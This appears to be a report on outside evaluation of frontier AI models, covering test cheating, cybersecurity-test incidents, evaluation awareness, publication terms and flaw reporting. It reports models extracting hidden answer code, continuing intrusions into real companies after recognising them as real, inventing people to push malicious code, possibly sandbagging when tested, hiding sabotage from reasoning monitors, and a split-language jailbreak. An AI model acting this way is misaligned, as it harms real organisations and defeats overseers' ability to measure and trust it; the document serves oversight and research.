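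A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a model tries 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its time horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards the eight attempts, the model has solved six of 12, which puts its horizon at about 16 hours.

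METR (2026) faced this choice in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
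| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR reported all three because each rule has a serious weakness. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

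The lowest figure alone would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would have suggested a huge advance. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion was less independent than one based on a good measurement of its own.

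METR also thinks the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so other evaluators could get a different rate from the same model. They should publish their instructions along with their scoring rule.

### When tests reached real systems

Hacking tests are risky because evaluators switch off safeguards and tell the model to attack something. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, had provided the simulated environments.

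In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually noted in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

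Anthropic and Irregular shared responsibility for these failures. Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, but Anthropic told the models in its prompt that it wasn't. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company checked the connection properly or noticed the attacks as they happened. Irregular had also chosen the fictional name and missed the real website in its background check. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company usually has to finish such evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. The company doesn't blame the deadline, but that is very little time to check thousands of long runs.

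Other developers used Irregular too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Google later confirmed, as Willison noted, that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A mistake by one specialist can therefore affect all the developers that hire it.

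Irregular said incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it didn't say how many simulations it had run in total. Security experts criticised this omission in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. A rate just below 1 in 10,000 would mean almost 100 incidents in a million simulations, but about ten in 100,000.

Anthropic's search also missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious, though a search like this can miss anything the first scan doesn't flag.

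AISI's incident in July was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. In ten of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

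AISI accepted that it had no live monitoring designed for the test and hadn't told the agents what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 sometimes broke them even when the prompt was correct, so the setup doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its models had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

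The models' rates are hard to compare. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In that one run, according to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left online. It might have behaved differently if tested alone.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. When it resumed them, it asked evaluators that use versions with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules:

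- Isolate the test from the internet by default and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment first, under close supervision.
- Confirm that every task is solvable.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor its reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Evaluators must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. Such a claim can be false, as it was in Irregular's tests, and the model may then treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

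According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in its hacking tests and is adding live monitoring. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and stopping conditions with outside testers. These precautions seem justified, but a model tested without internet access may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands, and small evaluators will need time and money to build the monitoring.

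### When a model recognises the test

Claude mistook real companies for part of a test. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which is known as evaluation awareness. This matters most when evaluators are looking for unwanted behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass.

To look for unwanted behaviour, an evaluator gives the model an ordinary task with an opportunity to lie, cheat or avoid oversight, without telling it to do any of these. The evaluator repeats the scenario many times, counts how often the model takes the opportunity, and reads its reasoning to rule out honest mistakes.

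Apollo Research used this approach to test whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. It let the model learn that a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its behaviour in 52 per cent of these runs, and in none of the comparison runs. The model may have avoided sandbagging because it was honest or because it thought someone was checking.

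Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could tell test transcripts from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In 2026 Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that developers were losing the ability to test models that don't think they are being watched.

METR saw a lot of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol as well. It found the model's open cheating partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This worry is reasonable, but it makes good behaviour hard to interpret.

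After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic studied Mythos 5 in more detail. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the run from a point before the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people.

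XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about why newer models did better. The models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested. Replays alone probably can't show which explanation is right, because a model could detect that a replay is a test too.

Running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test gives evaluators some evidence of whether a model behaves differently when it detects one. If the model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs with the signs and 6 per cent without them, awareness of the test is probably affecting the result. Equal rates are less informative, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Developers can also check records of real use of the model, which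 outsiders seldom see.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. To find a model's best performance, testers need the strongest setup they can build for it. To compare models fairly, they need to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost, and to check for five problems:

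- cheating;
- refusals that hide what a model can do;
- contamination, where the model has already seen the answers or can look them up;
- broken tasks;
- sandbagging.

Most of this is good advice whoever gives it. Cheating and contamination make a model look more capable than it is, while refusals and sandbagging make it look less capable, so checks for these problems don't all favour one result. OpenAI also wants evaluators to try hard to bring out dangerous abilities. Finding them could oblige it to add expensive safeguards, but isn't entirely against its interests, because a high score can also help sell the model.

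Some of the recommendations could benefit OpenAI more directly. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models' abilities through Codex at least once, which makes sense because many customers use Codex and a stripped-down harness could understate what the models can do. But OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' coding agents, and Codex may suit OpenAI's models best. An evaluator could repeat the comparison with a harness that none of the companies built and report both sets of scores.

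OpenAI also warns that testers with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a safeguard failure is. That's true if the claim being tested is about an amateur with an hour to spare, but a government's hackers might have millions of dollars. If the budget isn't fixed in advance, a developer could dismiss almost any successful attack as unrealistic.

OpenAI's guidance on getting the best from its models saves evaluators days of experimenting, but those who rely on it entirely will mostly test what OpenAI's staff have already thought of. Evaluators should spend part of their time on their own methods and record which method produced each result.

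The playbook deals mainly with how evaluators should work. It doesn't commit OpenAI to a minimum testing period, and it leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour. An evaluator with three days could follow most of the advice and still have too little time to read the transcripts.

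## Reporting what was found

The public can end up with a false impression even when evaluators measure a model accurately and report honestly. Suppose a developer commissions ten evaluations and four of them find serious problems. If the developer blocks publication of three of those four, readers will see seven reports, six of them reassuring. About 14 per cent of the published reports will describe serious problems, compared with 40 per cent of all the evaluations.

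A finding can also lose its force in less obvious ways. Each of the contract terms below limits one of them.

| What can distort the finding | Contract term that limits it |
|---|---|
| The developer must approve the report | The developer may correct facts and point out confidential details, but the evaluator decides the final text |
| The developer removes evidence | Every removal needs a written reason, and the evaluator may say what kind of evidence is missing and how much it matters |
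| The developer delays its reply | The evaluator may publish 20 working days after sending its draft, with or without a reply |
| A company leaves a study | The evaluator names all participants at the start and may say who left and when |
| The developer writes the summary | The developer prints the evaluator's own summary in full |
| The evaluator holds back to protect future access | The developer guarantees access to its next two major models, whatever the evaluator finds |

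Developers who read a draft may spot a factual mistake or a secret that the evaluator didn't recognise, but for that they need only the chance to comment and a narrow right to redact. If the developer must approve the whole text, it can hold up the report until the evaluator softens it, without readers knowing. Even without a veto, a developer's comments can change the impression a report gives. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. Those edits may well have improved the report, but emphasis and tone also affect which findings readers remember.

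Delays in publishing matter because models change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5, so a three-month dispute over a report on Opus 4.5 would have made the report much less useful. A longer wait is reasonable if the evaluator has found a weakness that criminals could exploit. The evaluator could then announce that the weakness exists but keep the method of exploiting it secret until the developer fixes it, up to a fixed limit such as 90 days.

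A developer's summary can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a system card reports that "an outside evaluator found no evidence that the model could take over a company network". In its own summary, the evaluator might have added that it had four days and tested the model on only 12 networks, too few to rule out a fairly high success rate.

Self-censorship is the hardest problem to solve by contract. Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, asked CNBC whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, can't stop an evaluator's hope of future access from influencing its current evaluation. Guaranteeing access to two more models mostly postpones the problem, because the evaluator will want a new agreement by the second. Renewing the guarantee well before it runs out would help.

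### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about these pressures. It describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

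Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning. Each company also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, then wrote a private report for each company.

METR wrote the public report and published it in May. The companies decided which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, and made minor edits to correct or add information.

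METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made those deployments very hard to stop. It expected that making them hard to stop would become substantially easier in the following months. The companies had no veto, which probably made it easier to publish such an unwelcome conclusion, though it was about the industry as a whole rather than any one company.

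METR let companies leave the study without a public announcement at any point before they approved the release of their confidential information. If a fifth company had joined and then left, the public report could have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. The option also gave the companies that stayed some power over METR, because METR could have lost part of its study if it upset one of them.

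Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful, but METR acknowledged that deciding what was important was subjective. Companies had removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR hadn't flagged those removals. The assurance also covers only METR's own conclusions, so it doesn't help readers with other questions, such as which company monitored its agents least carefully.

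METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the study. That need was one reason for the silent exit and made METR fairly reluctant to challenge redactions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor might do that, but METR didn't say whether it had been equally strict with flattering claims.

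METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier to recruit four rivals, but comparisons would help customers and lawmakers, and might push the weakest company to improve. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. One reader commented that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That seems right for this pilot, since any of the four companies could have refused to join.

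### The terms OpenAI disclosed in 2025

OpenAI had published some of its contract terms the previous November in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI says it reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results.

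Under one of the published excerpts, an evaluator may use its work in research or publications if the use is noncommercial, doesn't disclose confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing, although other parts of the contracts may do so.

The terms define confidential information broadly, to include unreleased models, their outputs and whatever the evaluator produces by using them, so an evaluator's own findings can become OpenAI's confidential information. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the date when the evaluator proposes to publish. If OpenAI shelved a model because of an outsider's alarming results, these terms would let it keep those results secret.

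Another, less restrictive excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about the public version of a model. But two years is a long time in this field, and the public version may behave differently from the one that worried the evaluator.

One excerpt also makes the contract terms confidential, so an evaluator might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had approved its report. OpenAI has allowed this at least once. METR opened its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol by saying that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval because METR had received sensitive information. The post came out about a month after the Frontier Risk Report, so METR's greater freedom in that project hadn't carried over to its ordinary pre-release testing. A lawyer can check a draft for secrets, but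 it is less clear why communications staff should have to approve it.

OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular as examples of work that evaluators published after its review. Evaluators can therefore sometimes publish even when they need OpenAI's approval, but readers can't tell from these reports what the drafts said or whether OpenAI turned down any others.

### The negotiations of October 2026

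A month after Amodei pledged to give up editorial control and OpenAI promised "editorial independence", Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

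Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

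Neither reply rules out what the sources described. Companies often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get, and both may have changed their position within a few days. Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over some reports. A new firm would have to earn editorial freedom from the company it was evaluating, which gives it a reason to be agreeable at first. Reuters didn't say whether Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, would have to accept this condition.

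The companies were worried that evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One source said the talks covered having employees watch the evaluators work. They also covered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures could prevent leaks, but staff may speak less openly when a colleague is listening. A ban on working for two companies at once would also make a small evaluator more dependent on one of them.

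### When a trade secret is also the evidence

A developer has a strong case for removing a detail if rivals could use it and readers don't need it to judge the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model took over 30 of 60 test networks and describes an unusual method the developer used to train it. Readers can judge how dangerous the model is without knowing the method, but not if the developer removes the score and leaves only "the model showed some hacking ability". OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo is meant to prevent such removals by ruling out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, as thezvi reports.

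But a detail that a developer wants to keep secret can also be the evidence for a finding. Suppose a developer uses a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage. The developer has also found that its models perform better when they do more of their reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator tells three versions of a model to sabotage 200 tasks each, and counts how often the monitor detects the sabotage.

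| Internal reasoning steps | Sabotage the monitor caught |
|---|---|
| 4 | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 16 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| 64 | 90 of 200 (45%) |

The developer plans to release the version with 64 steps and to use 256 in its next model. The evaluator concludes that the monitor misses more than half of the 64-step version's sabotage, probably because of the internal reasoning, and that the next model will probably be even harder to monitor.

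The numbers of steps would be very valuable to a rival because they show how far the developer has taken the technique. They are also the evidence for the evaluator's explanation and prediction. If the developer removed them, readers would still learn that the monitor caught only 45 per cent of the sabotage, but couldn't tell whether the internal reasoning or a fault in the monitor was responsible, or whether the problem was likely to get worse.

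The evaluator could replace the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", which would preserve the pattern and hide most of the secret. If the developer wanted to hide the technique altogether, no wording would satisfy both sides. The evaluator could then publish the 45 per cent, state its other conclusions, and note that the evidence for them was confidential. A government institute or a second evaluator could read the full report and say publicly whether the evidence supported those conclusions. The developer could also agree to release the numbers after a year, when they would be less useful to a rival.

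### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Secrecy about how models reason was also part of the background when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

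The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the suspected leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired all three a week after the phone checks.

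OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that they had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

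All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without details and only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but said that he had permission to talk to him about it and had removed company secrets.
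- Wang said OpenAI had told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and had reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said the access itself wasn't the problem.

The researchers also said in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

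Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that their communication with outsiders came up. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled. It may have evidence that it can't release for legal or privacy reasons, or the stated reasons may have been a pretext, as the researchers believe. It also isn't publicly known who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to the site. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that "mishandling" could mean anything from a pretext to a breach so serious that OpenAI had to act.

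Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and wanted answers by 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The questions show how much was still unknown, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI retaliated.

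The dismissals could make future evaluations harder even if OpenAI was justified. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what to avoid, so their safest choice may be to say as little as possible to an evaluator.

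### Protecting evaluators and the staff who speak to them

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this with METR. According to The Wall Street Journal, it told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as the internal designs of its models. Employees can then tell what they may share before they speak. But in the monitoring example, the evaluator needed to know about the internal design, so a rule like this also needs a way to ask for exceptions.

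A developer could give staff and evaluators an approved channel that records their messages. The records would help protect an employee falsely accused of leaking and help the company prove a real leak. Evaluators should also be able to interview staff without a manager present and to leave names out of their reports. These steps won't always hide a source. If only four people work on a monitor, their manager may easily guess who criticised it, so the evaluator should look for documents that support the same point.

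Before a developer fires someone over contact with an evaluator, a board committee or an outside lawyer could review the evidence and give the employee written reasons. The company could still dismiss an employee who had passed secrets to a rival, but it would have to convince someone other than the managers the employee might have criticised.

Evaluators also need protection, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants robust protections against interference from the companies its members evaluate. A developer can retaliate without an open threat, for example by refusing access to its next model or cutting the evaluator's computing power. The contract could allow the developer to end access early only for specified reasons, such as a security breach, and let the evaluator publish that access had ended early. The developer could also promise not to sue over a report that had gone through the agreed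 review.

Evaluators and staff may also need to warn a government about an urgent danger. OpenAI's published excerpts let assessors disclose what a law or court order requires, but don't mention voluntary warnings. Whistleblower laws may not protect employees who speak to an evaluator such as METR, because these laws often cover reports to managers or public authorities, and METR is neither. The contract could therefore name the authorities that evaluators may contact without permission, and the developer could give its staff the same right in writing.

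### Questions for reading a system card

Many readers will learn about an outside evaluation only from the developer's system card. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, recommends that evaluators disclose enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. These questions help to check whether the "external testing" part of a system card does so:

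- Who wrote this passage, and has the evaluator published its own report?
- Who chose the evaluator, and what did it receive in money, computing power or other benefits?
- Which version of the model did it test, and how does that version differ from the released one?
- How long did it have, and what access did it lack?
- What exactly did it test, how many times, and what result would have counted as worrying?
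- Could the developer veto or edit the report, or only remove confidential details?
- Does the evaluator say whether any evidence important to its conclusions is missing?
- Does the card list every outside evaluator that started work on the model, including any that left or didn't publish?
- Where did the evaluator and the developer disagree, and what did the developer change as a result?

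## Testing without the developer's invitation

A system card usually covers only tests by outsiders the developer invited. Other researchers test the released product on their own initiative. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to give up control of four matters, and a developer already lacks control of three of them when researchers work uninvited. It doesn't choose or pay the researchers, doesn't set their question, and has no contract that lets it hold back their report. It still controls the fourth, their access.

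Uninvited researchers can test a model only after release, when people are already using it. The developer may change the product halfway through a study, making the early results impossible to repeat. With access only to the public product, the researchers can prove that a flaw exists but can seldom rule one out, and they can't see whether the developer's staff already knew about a problem.

Uninvited testers may also have their own interests. Some work for rivals, and others are in a legal dispute with the developer or hope to make their name with a dramatic finding.

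### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red teamers try to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies. The bans are meant to deter misuse, but they also apply to someone checking whether a chatbot would help a stalker. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they sometimes chose milder subjects, such as offensive text instead of offensive images, to stay out of trouble. These conversations were informal and did not include anyone the rules had deterred completely.

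Developers can enforce their terms by suspending accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who had tested whether its image generator copied existing work. Suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

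An academic who loses an account may have to stop other projects that depend on it. Longpre said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers also worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies they test. A criminal with a stolen credit card has less to lose, so these rules may deter researchers more than criminals.

Researchers who download a model and run it on their own computers have no account to lose. This was one reason so much uninvited testing in 2024 used Meta's Llama models. The number of published flaws in a model is a poor guide to its safety because that number depends partly on how easy the model is to test.

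### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Researchers in the United States also worry about two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits, and sometimes criminal charges, against people who use a computer without permission or in ways their permission doesn't cover. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

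In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not bring charges under the first law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). Testing whether a chatbot discriminates, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

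Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule, but in 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office did not think the rule applied to using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting round limits on how fast someone can send requests. Researchers who use only these methods therefore have a good defence, but those who break encryption to study bias may still be at risk.

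The office also found too little evidence that the law was deterring researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* reports that the head of the office attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. She was probably right about accounts, because a company can close any new account a suspended researcher opens, even though opening it doesn't break the copyright rule.

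The U.S. Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every three years. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives supporters of new exemptions until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence in the current round. At the state level, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten bills it examined protected security researchers who use AI models in their work.

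It's hard to say how likely a lawsuit is. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues describe concern ordinary computer security or social media research. The closest AI example is OpenAI's argument, in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. But a student without a lawyer may sensibly avoid even a small risk of being sued.

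### Nowhere to send the report

A researcher who finds a flaw may have trouble reporting it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that build models, only 8 per cent had no channel.

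A company with a reporting channel may still reject reports of some kinds of flaws. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, but only three accepted reports of them. Google's reasons for rejecting them were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense if the danger is to other customers' data, but not if the user is asking how to hurt someone.

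Flaws that affect several developers are even harder to report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and public databases. The systems had between seven and 53 questions, and only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. If a researcher tells only one company, users of other companies' models may therefore remain exposed.

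### The proposals of 2025

In 2025 a group of 34 authors proposed a three-part system for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

First, researchers would follow published rules of engagement and fill in a standard flaw report. They would identify the system, give the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. They would also state how often the flaw appears, because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time.

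Second, developers would accept reports of safety problems as well as security ones, and would promise not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher had broken the rules. This promise is called a legal safe harbour. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered a weaker version, because each reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

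Third, a coordination centre would send each report to every organisation that needed it and set a date for publication. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how organisations could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might ask for every report tagged "Llama 3.3", for instance, and a government agency for every report about cybersecurity.

The authors included people from Google and Microsoft, which would receive such reports, and from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell reporting services. The proposal therefore draws on practical experience, but HackerOne and Bugcrowd would gain business from it.

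### Following one flaw

Suppose a graduate student discovers that chatbots will explain how to steal someone's identity if she splits the request between two languages. The trick works in 24 of 60 attempts on Developer A's chatbot. It also works on chatbots from Developers B and C, and on a bank's assistant that runs on C's model.

Under present practice, A suspends her account on day 5, before she has finished testing. On day 10 she writes to A, whose reporting programme excludes jailbreaks, and fills in a different form for B. She can't find a way to report the flaw to C and doesn't know that the bank uses C's model. B fixes the flaw by day 60. She publishes on day 100, so C and the bank learn about the flaw at the same time as any criminals who read her paper. C takes 30 days to fix it, until day 130.

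Under the proposal, she agrees to A's rules before she starts, and A restores her account after an appeal. On day 10 she sends one report to the coordination centre, which forwards it to all three developers and the bank. C again needs 30 days, but now finishes on day 40. A asks for more time, and the centre sets publication for day 120. She uses the wait to check whether the fixes stop new versions of the trick or only her original wording.

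In this invented case, C's users are safe 90 days sooner because C hears about the flaw 90 days sooner. The proposal would help much less if C didn't act on the report, since the centre couldn't order C to fix the flaw.

FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required questions, already provides part of this system. It can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases. Longpre and colleagues improved the form after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but they have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

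### Safe harbours, access programmes and bounties

Developers can support outside researchers in several ways, which differ in how much control the developer keeps. In a researcher access programme, the developer approves applicants and may give them free or deeper access to its models. In a bug bounty, it pays people who find certain kinds of flaw.

| | Who sets the scope | Who receives money | What researchers may publish |
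|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | The researcher, within published rules | Nobody, so researchers need their own funding | Their findings, usually after about 90 days |
| Researcher access programme | The researcher proposes and the developer approves | Researchers may receive free credits | Whatever the programme's terms allow |
| Bug bounty | The developer | Anyone whose finding qualifies | Whatever the bounty's terms allow, which may be nothing |

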